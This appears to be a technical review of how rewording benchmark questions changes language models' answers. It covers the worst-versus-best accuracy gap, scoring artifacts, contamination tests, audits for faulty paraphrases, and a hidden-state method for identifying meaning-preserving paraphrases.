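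The eight target models have downloadable weights and between 7 and 34 billion parameters. Each answered 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MATH-Hard (difficult multi-step mathematics). They ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Repeating a prompt should then reproduce the answer, so a flip points to the change in the text rather than random sampling.

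### The gap between worst and best accuracy

Reported accuracy is the usual score, on the original wordings. Worst accuracy counts a problem only if the model gets the original and every rewording right. Best accuracy counts it if the model gets at least one version right. Thakur and colleagues call it negative drift when a model is right on the original and wrong on some rewording, and positive drift when it is wrong on the original and right on some rewording. As shares of all problems, these give

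Worst = Reported − Negative drift

Best = Reported + Positive drift

The gap between best and worst accuracy is therefore the share of problems on which the model flipped at least once. This gap averaged 74.7 percentage points across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with 45.9 points from negative drift and 28.8 from positive drift. On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported accuracy of 93.4%, a worst accuracy of 38.2% and a best accuracy of 99.2%.

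Phi-4 would score 38.2% on GSM8K only if someone picked, for each problem, a wording that it fails on, wherever one exists. An ordinary version of the benchmark wouldn't produce either extreme. The gap between the extremes can't shrink as the evaluator adds rewordings, and it usually grows. In a separate analysis with roughly 13 rewordings per problem, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once. Testing a single rewording identified 30% of those problems, or about a fifth of all problems, and testing five identified 74%.

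### How much of the gap is arithmetic

A simple calculation, which Thakur and colleagues do not make, shows how far the worst score falls merely because it demands so many correct answers in a row. Suppose Phi-4 had a 93.4% chance of being right on every wording of every problem, and its errors were independent of each other. It would get an original and 13 rewordings all right with probability

0.934¹⁴ ≈ 0.38

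and an original and 20 rewordings with probability 0.934²¹ ≈ 0.24. Both numbers matter because Thakur and colleagues give an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and "roughly 13" in another. GSM8K had fewer than MMLU, so its own average is probably below 20.2. The same calculation for some other results gives:

| Model and benchmark | Reported accuracy | Worst, if errors were independent (13 rewordings) | Worst, if errors were independent (20 rewordings) | Measured worst |
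|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 94.8% | 47% | 33% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 38% | 24% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 16% | 6% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 7% | 2% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 80.6% | 5% | 1% | 21.4% |

For the two strongest results, an error rate of 5% to 7%, scattered across the wordings, is enough to produce a fall from above 90% to below 40%, even if rewording itself causes no extra errors. The fall is therefore poor evidence that a model is more fragile than its ordinary error rate implies.

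The calculation doesn't explain why Phi-4 fails different problems when the wording changes. If its errors came only from the difficulty of the problems, it would fail the same 6.6% of them in every wording, and its worst accuracy would still be 93.4%. At temperature 0, something about the text must have changed which problems it failed.

Errors were not really independent either. In the last three rows, the measured worst accuracy is well above the calculated one, so the mistakes must have recurred on the same problems. Even Phi-4 on GSM8K got four of the 500 problems wrong in every wording, which would practically never happen if errors were independent. The close match between its measured and calculated worst accuracy may be partly luck, because recurring mistakes raise the measured value while rewordings harder than the originals lower it.

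A measure that barely depends on the number of wordings would be easier to interpret. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use one. They let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and split its variance in two:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variation between items in their average correctness over all wordings, and V_prompt is the average variation in correctness among wordings of the same item. If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, all the variance would be in V_prompt. It would all be in V_item if rewording never changed whether the model answered correctly. For the models the researchers tested, V_prompt made up as much as half the total variance, although their changes included typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases. They ran each prompt once, so they treat V_prompt as an upper limit on the effect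 of wording, because some of it may be variation between runs.

### Which rewordings break answers

Some kinds of rewording do much more harm than others, whereas random errors would make them all about equally harmful. In BenchDrift, models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when the rewording broke a problem into explicit sub-questions, but 11.7% when it added whitespace. The models also largely agreed on which rewordings hurt. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the rewordings by damage separately for each model, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. This pattern is better evidence of a real wording effect than the 74.7 points.

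The whitespace result is a useful baseline. Models lose about one correct answer in nine when extra spaces are added, even though no word changes, so a 12% drop after rewording isn't evidence that they are sensitive to language in particular. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the gender result alone isn't evidence of bias. Similarly, if a near-miss rewrite changes a model's answer, the model may have registered the new meaning, or it may have reacted as it does to almost any edit.

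The 48.9% figure also calls for caution. When a problem about the thickness of four books was reworded with sub-questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The excerpt of the rewording that Thakur and colleagues print contains several questions but none of the thicknesses. If the full text also lacked them, the paraphrase was faulty and Phi-4's reply was correct.

Instead of having humans check the validator and judge, Thakur and colleagues reran the experiment with other models in those roles. With the same generator but a different validator and judge, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. In the three alternative set-ups, the average gap between best and worst was 60 to 62 points, so about 13 points of the headline figure depend on which language models did the checking. The ranking of the target models by fragility hardly changed.

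Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. In all 12 combinations with a reported accuracy above 60%, models lost more problems to rewording than they gained. Much of this is a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 95% can gain at most five percentage points. More surprisingly, rewording led models to miss even 18.5% of the problems they had answered correctly with the highest probabilities, compared with 38.1% of those they had answered correctly with the lowest.

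### Averages move less than single answers

Most people who read a benchmark score want to know what the model would get on a typical wording, and a typical rewording changes the score much less than the worst one does. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They gave these to 34 models and assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark by drawing one wording per question at random.

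Scores mostly fell when questions were reworded. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on typical mixed versions, and only one did worse. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a Kendall's tau (which is 1 when two rankings are identical) above 0.9 on every benchmark. But an average model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

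Many of the changes caused by rewording cancel out in the average score. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Average accuracy over all wordings usually stayed within five points of the original score, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Yet up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting verdicts, such as right for one wording and wrong for another. For example, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whether it was scored on the original wording or by the most frequent verdict across wordings, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions.

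Their paraphrases were plainer than many of BenchDrift's, and human annotators confirmed that the meaning was unchanged in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. GPT-4.1's score still fell from 94.0% on the original GSM8K questions to an average of 89.7% over all wordings. It was inconsistent on 15% of the problems, compared with 61% for Phi-4 in BenchDrift. The two studies tested different models and may have used different numbers of rewordings, but the comparison suggests that careful paraphrasing removes much but not all of the instability.

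Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes in vocabulary and grammar separately. Across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.72 points on average. Changing only the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, lowered it by 1.64 points. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. Synonyms lowered word overlap with the correct answer by 3.38 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 2.72.

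Part of the 7.72 points probably comes from questions that the rewording damaged. In the example Kostić and colleagues print, the synonym step turns the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase names Abraham Maslow's theory, so even a student who knew the theory might hesitate.

Kostić and colleagues report measurements similar to those of Lunardi and colleagues, although the first group calls leaderboards brittle and the second calls model rankings relatively stable. Kostić and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.98 or 0.99 on MMLU and between 0.87 and 0.93 on SQuAD and a test of clinical advice. An evaluator could use such rankings to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between closely ranked models.

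Paraphrasing lowers some stronger models' scores much more than others'. Romanou and colleagues tried three styles of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the most harmful style for each. That style lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points on average, but it lowered the score of GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.66 points. Typos and spacing errors lowered both scores more, by 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may even make questions easier by standardising the language, which would hide some of the sensitivity that real users would encounter.

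### The wording of the answer options

In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the options can also affect scores. A common scoring method computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A wrong option can then be chosen over the correct one because its wording is more familiar.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a remedy called ParaEval. It gives each option up to six wordings and scores the option by whichever the model finds most probable:

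sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

Here q is the question and aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th wording of option i. The model's answer is the option with the highest sᵢ. Wrong options get alternative wordings too, so the correct option has no advantage.

One small model was trained on English documents, and another on the same documents after machine translation into Spanish and back. Apart from what the translation lost, the two sets of training text contained the same facts in different words. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models scored 72.3% and 70.0% under standard scoring, and 70.4% and 70.3% under ParaEval. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, the gap between them was 4.4 points under standard scoring and 1.3 points in the opposite direction under ParaEval.

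Janeiro and colleagues also tested rewording only the correct option or only the wrong ones. Replacing just the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised their smallest models' accuracy on ARC-Easy by about eight points, and doing this only to the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Those shifts overstate the effect of an ordinary rewording, because the reworded options use the most probable of several wordings while the others have only one. When all options were reworded this way, the first model's score moved by only two points.

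An evaluator who compares hidden states for the question alone would miss any such change in the options, so the comparison has to include the options too.

### Memorised wording

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each on roughly 300 easy and 300 hard ARC questions. Each model answered the published questions and then versions paraphrased by the other model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the paraphrased versions. Navarro Carranza suggests that one cause may be that the models saw the exact text of the original questions in training.

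These drops alone can't establish memorisation. Navarro Carranza did not search the training data for the questions, and found that some paraphrases had added or lost information.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, had a better test because they analysed models whose exposure to the questions was known. These were copies of Llama-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark questions. For each copy, Xiao and Cheng took the drop in score from the original questions to the paraphrases and subtracted the drop that Llama-2 showed before fine-tuning. The excess drop was 18.7 points on average for models that had trained on the test questions, and −1.2 points for two control models that had trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions.

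Memorised wording can therefore cause larger drops than those on ARC. But subtracting the drop in models that had not seen the original wording is essential. On HellaSwag, those models also fell by about 21 points, because paraphrasing the deliberately misleading endings made the items harder for all models. An evaluator who looked only at the raw drop would have wrongly concluded that they had all memorised the items.

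Among 47 publicly released models, the excess drop was usually negligible, with a median of zero and a 95th percentile of 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Scoring the models on paraphrases left their ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997. Copies of Llama-2 trained on the paraphrases scored higher on them than on the originals, so a published set of paraphrases can become contaminated like any other test.

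Memorising the published wording also doesn't explain why a model would fail the original question but answer a paraphrase correctly, and Faghih and colleagues found many such cases. It can only explain flips in the other direction, from a correct answer on the original to a wrong one on the paraphrase.

### Errors in the scoring

Some flips come entirely from how answers are scored. A program that looks for a fixed phrase may accept "12" and reject "a dozen", and changing the prompt can make the model switch from one form to the other. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring rules cause much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to models.

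In one study, researchers gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, the harder ARC set, they first scored the open models by the probability each model assigned to the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

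Rankings can also be stable without a language model as judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, they were about as stable as under the judge (0.959 and 0.965).

Some verdicts still flipped between correct and incorrect when people marked the answers. Annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Better scoring makes averages much steadier, but about a quarter of the questions still have at least one flip. Hua and colleagues varied only the template, so their results don't rule out a larger effect from rewording the questions. BenchDrift already uses a judge that accepts equivalent answers, so rigid matching probably doesn't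 explain most of its gap.

Comparing a model's hidden states on the original and reworded questions can't reveal a scoring error. The states may be nearly identical and both answers correct, while the scoring program marks only one of them right. This looks the same as a small difference in hidden states changing the model's answer from right to wrong, so an evaluator has to read the answers to tell which happened.

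## Finding faulty paraphrases without looking inside the model

An evaluator can also look for faulty paraphrases by studying many models' answers or by comparing each paraphrase with its original. Thomas and Thomas (2026) did this in *FormInv* with mathematical theorems, where a faithful restatement must also be true. They took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and had GPT-4o restate each one in up to eight ways. Most of their results come from 50 of these theorems, with about six restatements each. Nine models judged every statement true or false.

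### Families of restatements and the audit

Thomas and Thomas call each way of restating a theorem a family. One family reverses a comparison, so that √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x. Another unpacks a definition, so that "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors". Others substitute synonyms, change quantifiers, notation or mathematical register, or switch between active and passive voice. The connective family replaces logical linking words, such as "if and only if" with "exactly when". For each restatement, GPT-4o received the theorem, a description of the family and an instruction to preserve the exact logical content.

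Four of the models failed an average of 22.2% of the statements in the connective family, compared with 4.0% to 8.7% in the other families. Either the linking words in these statements confuse models, or some of the restatements were false and the models were right to reject them.

The audit tries to distinguish faulty restatements from model mistakes by counting how many models fail. It flags a restatement as suspect if at least six of the nine models reject it after accepting the original. The models' average failure rate was about 7%. If their mistakes were independent, six or more would fail the same sound restatement only about once in 120,000 cases, so a faulty restatement would be a much likelier explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons while GPT-4o failed none, which suggests a weakness in Claude Sonnet rather than faulty restatements.

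One flagged restatement was based on the theorem that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o rewrote this as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each." The phrase "exactly when" adds the converse, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. A model that correctly answered "false" was therefore marked wrong under the answer key.

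Two annotators found the same kind of error in 7 of 15 connective restatements (47%), and the audit had flagged all seven. With only 15 items, the true rate could be roughly 25% to 70%. Thomas and Thomas call all seven errors confirmed in one passage, but an appendix counts five confirmed errors across all families, only two of them in connective restatements, so it's unclear how clear-cut the seven were. Removing them roughly halved the family's failure rate, to about 11%.

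### Consistency scores and the number of rewordings

Thomas and Thomas define three measures of consistency. The semantic consistency rate (SCR) is the share of theorems for which a model gets every wording right. The invariance gap is calculated for one theorem at a time:

IG = √( p(1 − p) )

Here p is the share of the theorem's wordings that the model gets right. The gap is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, even a wrong one, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model gets half the wordings right. Because the gap depends only on p, its average follows accuracy closely and adds little information.

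Accuracy across the nine models ranged from 86% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96% for DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, while SCR ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. As with BenchDrift's worst accuracy, much of the wider spread in SCR results from how it is calculated, because a model has to get about seven statements right for each theorem.

To correct for this, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the statements 10,000 times and recalculated SCR. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy and the number of wordings per theorem but breaks any link between wordings of the same theorem. The spread in SCR was 40.3 points with shuffled answers and 32 points with the real ones, so the real spread isn't evidence that models differ in consistency beyond what their accuracy implies. The real SCRs were about nine points higher than the shuffled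 ones on average, because a model's failures tended to fall on the same theorems.

The third measure, the conditional inconsistency rate (CIR), covers only the theorems a model gets right in their original wording. It is the share of these that the model gets wrong in at least one restatement that passed the audit. On the 43 theorems that all the models got right in the original wording, CIR ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku.

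Thomas and Thomas argue that CIR avoids the problem of multiplying accuracies. It does compare models on the same theorems, but it still counts a theorem if any of about six restatements fails. Accuracy on these statements ranged from 87% to 97%. If errors were independent, six restatements would give failure rates of 1 − 0.87⁶ ≈ 57% and 1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%, a gap about as large as the one observed. CIR therefore shows that rewording changes answers on theorems the models had judged correctly, but its value, like SCR's, depends on the number of restatements.

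Because all the theorems are true, a model that always answered "true" would score 100% on accuracy and SCR. As a control, Thomas and Thomas wrote a near-miss rewrite of each of the 50 theorems, a version made false by one small edit, such as dropping a condition or reversing an implication. They tested two models this way. On a balanced set of true and false statements, Claude Sonnet judged about 93% correctly and Claude Haiku about 89%, so neither was simply answering "true".

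### When models agree for the wrong reason

The audit can detect a faulty restatement only if the fault changes the models' answers. In a separate test on university mathematics, Thomas and Thomas wrote deliberately faulty restatements. The audit caught all eight that changed a statement from true to false or the reverse, but missed one whose original was already false. It would also fail to catch near-miss rewrites that keep the same answer.

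They also ran the audit on MathCheck, a published benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, with four models and a threshold of three failures. It flagged 4 of 129 groups. When they read some of the problems, they found faults in four groups that the audit had not flagged. In one, "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which on a strict reading means five times as old. The models gave the expected answer anyway, perhaps because they treated the two phrases as equivalent, as most people would.

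The opposite mistake is to discard a sound paraphrase because the models share a weakness. One flagged MathCheck problem changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes", and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting to hours. Thomas and Thomas count the rewording as faulty, but the two durations are equal, so unless something else in the problem changed, the rewording was sound and the models made an elementary mistake. An evaluator who deleted the problem would then miss a real failure.

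Deleting flagged items also affects rankings. Without the four groups, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth among the four models, because it had answered three of them correctly and the other models had answered none. That is fair if all three rewordings were faulty, but if any was merely difficult, GPT-4o lost credit for solving it.

Models make the same mistakes often enough that the estimate of one in 120,000 is far too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models fail the same multiple-choice item, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using better models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that pairs of more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong.

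Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated and 3.7% of the time when the correlation is 0.3. The audit would miss false restatements that both models accept.

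Gorbett and colleagues also compared 15 open models' stated verdicts with those of probes trained on the models' hidden states. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were about as correlated between models (0.28) as those of the stated verdicts (0.25). Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probes but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. An evaluator who compares hidden states in several open models therefore can't assume that the models' mistakes are independent.

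A more informative audit would also consider which models fail. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on an item that is hard but sound, and worse on an item whose answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this idea to 114 models and seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious were mislabelled or subjective. It looked for wrong answer keys in general, but a paraphrase that changes the question and keeps the old answer often has a wrong key. The method would need many more than nine models, and it too would miss faults that leave the correct answer unchanged.

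### Sentence-embedding similarity

The external check most similar to comparing hidden states uses an embedding model, a separate model trained to turn each text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The evaluator computes the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original item and its paraphrase. This also works for closed models, because it doesn't use the model under test.

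In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used this check on instructions that tell a language model how to grade answers. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each instruction. The average similarity between wordings was 0.93, although they shared only 38% of their words. This is consistent with successful paraphrasing, but there are no scores for near-miss rewrites to compare it with. A version that asked for a slightly different judgement might also have scored about 0.93, because it would still be about grading the same kind of answer.

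One of their pairs illustrates the difficulty. To pass, a response must be "understandable" under the first wording and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the second, so a response that takes some effort to follow could pass the first and fail the second.

Subasic and colleagues then checked whether the models graded consistently. They used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Repeating the same instruction gave 0.89, while changing the wording gave an average of 0.40 across models and tasks, though they report 0.24 elsewhere. Human annotators who worked from the different wordings still reached 0.80, so small differences in meaning probably explain only part of the models' inconsistency.

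Pairs with higher embedding similarity did not produce more consistent grades (the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant). However, the similarities all lay between 0.92 and 0.95, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect, which weakens the evidence against embeddings.

Embeddings also respond to wording. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested five embedding models on pairs of texts whose similarity people had rated. Paraphrasing the texts lowered the correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings by an average of 3.9 points, on a scale where perfect correlation is 100. Imperfect paraphrases may explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that a fixed threshold would reject some faithful paraphrases because their wording differs. Thomas and Thomas also think embeddings can't detect errors like the false "exactly when", but they don't report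 testing this.

### A second model as judge

A language model can judge whether two texts mean the same thing, much as BenchDrift's validator did. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how often such a judge is wrong. The paper studies models that outline an object in an image when given a written request, and searches for rewordings that make those models fail. To test whether an automatic detector could recognise valid paraphrases, the researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand.

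When Qwen3-32B judged alone, only about half of the rewordings the detector accepted were valid (a precision of 0.48 to 0.53). Some of the faulty ones were more like riddles. One described a sauce as a somewhat fluid component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, which could also describe oil or dressing.

Adding two filters raised the best setup's precision to 0.671. One required an embedding similarity above 0.825, and the other rejected changes in capitalisation or final punctuation. Zinkovich and colleagues don't give false acceptance and false rejection rates, but their figures imply that about 111 of the 310 rewordings were valid, which is enough to work them out:

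| Detector | Precision | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with its best prompt | 0.530 | about 47% | about 5% |
| The same, with both filters | 0.671 | about 23% | about 15% |

These rates come from unusually difficult material. Many of the rewordings came from programs that search for failures, and 60 of the pairs were chosen for their length. On an ordinary set in which 90% of rewordings are faithful, about 3% of the pairs the same filtered detector accepted would be faulty. However, the detector could do worse on new pairs, because Zinkovich and colleagues chose the similarity threshold using the same 310 pairs on which they measured its performance. Even so, an internal check that can't beat 23% and 15% on similar material would improve little on a detector that anyone can run using only the text.

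Judges score much better on ordinary paraphrases. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, and it judged that only five had changed in meaning. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. But when nearly every rewording is faithful, a judge that accepted everything would also agree with people most of the time, so the 94% agreement doesn't show that GPT-5 would catch the faulty ones.

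Language models judge similarity less reliably for longer texts. Frank and Afli compared three models' similarity ratings with human ratings and found an average rank correlation above 0.8 for texts of fewer than ten words, but 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more. Many benchmark questions, including the lamp problem, have at least 20 words.

Faghih and colleagues combined two tests. GPT-4.1 mini first judged whether a rewording asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model then checked that each text followed from the other. The second test suits errors like the false "exactly when", because the restatement does not follow from the original theorem. Human annotators still rejected a few percent of the pairs that passed both tests. The researchers reached the same conclusions about inconsistency when they repeated the analysis with a stricter panel of model judges.

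### Human raters

People can notice when a question and its answer no longer fit together after paraphrasing. Janeiro and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which two terms describe weather. One option, "wind direction and amount of erosion", was paraphrased as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The meaning is the same, but both annotators objected because the new option no longer consists of two terms. An embedding of the option alone could not reveal this problem.

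Human judgements depend on what the raters are asked, and raters often disagree. Subasic and colleagues asked three people to rate whether each pair of grading instructions required the same task, which is more relevant to an evaluator than whether the texts are similar. The average rating was 76 out of 100, with an inter-rater kappa of 0.78. The two annotators in FormInv reached a kappa of only 0.47 before they discussed their disagreements, even though theorems have exact meanings. Evaluators should therefore test an internal check against labels from several people and report the disputed pairs separately.

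Reading every pair takes a lot of work, so an evaluator could use automatic checks to decide which pairs people read first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used unusual patterns in models' answers to pick questions for expert review, and up to 84% of those questions had problems. People would also have to read a random sample of the pairs that no check flagged, because all the MathCheck faults that Thomas and Thomas found by hand were in unflagged pairs.

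## Evidence that models hold a shared internal state for paraphrases

Comparing hidden states can improve on these text-based checks only if paraphrases share some internal state that near-miss rewrites lack. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) offer the strongest evidence for this shared state in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. For each of 1,400 questions and requests, they looked for a part of the hidden state that stays nearly the same across paraphrases but changes when the meaning changes. They then swapped that part between sentences to test whether the model's output depends on it.

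### The sentences and the models

The dataset has 57,400 sentences in 1,400 groups, covering 13 domains. Each group consists of one original sentence, 20 paraphrases, 10 sentences on the same topic that ask something else, and 10 on other topics. One group includes:

- Original: "What is the official language of France?"
- Paraphrase: "Which language holds official status in France?"
- Near-miss rewrite: "What is the national currency of France?"
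- Off-topic question: "What is the longest river in South America?"

The near-miss rewrite shares five of the original's seven words and the paraphrase shares only three, so a word-overlap check would wrongly choose the near-miss. Other groups are easier, such as one where a paraphrase of a request about the hunting behavior of domestic cats only replaces "behavior" with "habits".

The sentences are synthetic, and some of the labels are debatable. One sentence asks for a description of the cognitive benefits of regular meditation. "Explain the mental effects of consistent meditation practice" is labeled a paraphrase of it, while a request for the "psychological benefits" is labeled a change of meaning. Many readers would find the second closer to the original, because effects aren't always benefits.

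Dasgupta and colleagues split each group in half. They used one half (ten paraphrases, five near-miss rewrites and five off-topic sentences) to find the shared part of the last token's hidden state, and kept the other half for testing. They did this for nine open models with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

### How the method finds the shared component

Let z be the original's hidden state at some layer and zᵢ the state of its i-th paraphrase. The difference Δzᵢ = zᵢ − z shows how far, and in which direction, the rewording moved the state. The method summarises the n paraphrases in a matrix

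S_par = (1/n) Σᵢ Δzᵢ Δzᵢᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀ S_par v is the average squared movement along v when only the wording changes. A second matrix, S_chg, does the same for the sentences with changed meaning. A useful direction is one along which changes of meaning move the state a lot and changes of wording move it little, so the method looks for large values of

λ(v) = vᵀ S_chg v / vᵀ S_par v

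At a maximum, the derivative of this ratio with respect to v is zero, which gives

S_chg v = λ S_par v

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve. Each solution is a direction v with an eigenvalue λ, which equals the ratio's value along v.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first mostly reflects how a request is phrased, and the second mostly reflects what it asks about France. Two paraphrases differ from the original by (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5), and two sentences with changed meaning differ by (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Then S_par has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, S_chg has 1 and 4, and both have zeros elsewhere. The ratio of S_chg to S_par is 1/4 = 0.25 along the first direction and 4/0.25 = 16 along the second, so the method keeps the second direction.

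In the full space, the paraphrases are 2.06 from the original and the changed-meaning sentences are 2.24 from it, which is barely enough to separate them. Along the selected direction, the distances are 0.5 and 2, so the two groups are much easier to tell apart.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers (4,096 in most of these models), and ten paraphrases leave most directions with no measured movement at all. The ratio would then involve dividing by zero, so the method adds a small constant ε, such as 0.0001, to the diagonal of S_par. It keeps the 32 directions with the highest ratios and turns them into a matrix U of perpendicular directions of length 1. It then splits the state into

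z_shared = U Uᵀ z and z_rest = z − z_shared

Dasgupta and colleagues call these the invariant and nuisance components. The split is specific to each group, model and layer.

To check that the labels matter, the researchers compared their directions with those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation without using labels. They measured how much of the squared difference between two groups' average states fell outside the chosen directions. With their method, this share was 1% to 2% in the main results. In a layer-by-layer comparison on one pair of groups, it was mostly below 1% with their method and roughly 30% to 70% with principal component analysis. The directions in which hidden states vary most are evidently not the ones that distinguish one question from another.

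### Exchanging the shared component

In the main experiment, the model processes the original sentence up to a chosen layer. The researchers then replace the shared component of the last token's state with that of a donor sentence:

h_new = h + (h_shared of the donor − h_shared)

The remaining layers run on the altered state, and KL divergence measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved. The donor is a held-out paraphrase, a sentence with changed meaning from the same group, or a sentence from an unrelated group. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the rest of the state, keeping the shared component fixed. The ranges across the nine models are:

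| Donor | KL after swapping the shared component | KL after swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Changed meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Unrelated group | 0.974–0.991 | 0.014–0.105 |

The bottom row covers three groups. For a sense of scale, consider a model that gives one next token a probability of 90%, with all other tokens grouped as a single alternative. Using natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 0.04 corresponds to that probability falling to about 80%, 0.37 to 50%, and 0.98 to 24%.

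In all nine models, a shared component from a sentence with changed meaning moved the output eight to ten times as much as one from a paraphrase. The check depends on this difference, which is unlikely to be an accident because it appeared consistently in models from different developers.

A further test used 200 short reasoning problems that look more like benchmark items. In one, Maya lives in Brookfield, which is in Canada, and the changed version puts Brookfield in France. Averaged over all models, swapping the shared component gave a KL divergence of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for swapping the rest. Dasgupta and colleagues don't separate these results by donor, so the results don't establish that paraphrases of the problems were interchangeable.

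### How far the result can be trusted

With so few paraphrases, some directions may look stable only because none of the sampled paraphrases varied along them. If the two-number example had a third number that was the same in the original and both paraphrases but differed by 0.1 in the changed-meaning sentences, its ratio would be 0.01/0.0001 = 100, far above the 16 of the direction that carries the meaning. The ratio would be this high despite the small difference because neither paraphrase changed the third number.

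The results on the held-out sentences partly address this objection. If the selected directions were stable only by luck, new paraphrases would vary along them, and swapping would change the output. Swapping barely changed the output for the ten new paraphrases in each group. But these were written in the same way as the first ten, so paraphrases in a different style, such as BenchDrift's retellings for a chef or a detective, could still vary along those directions.

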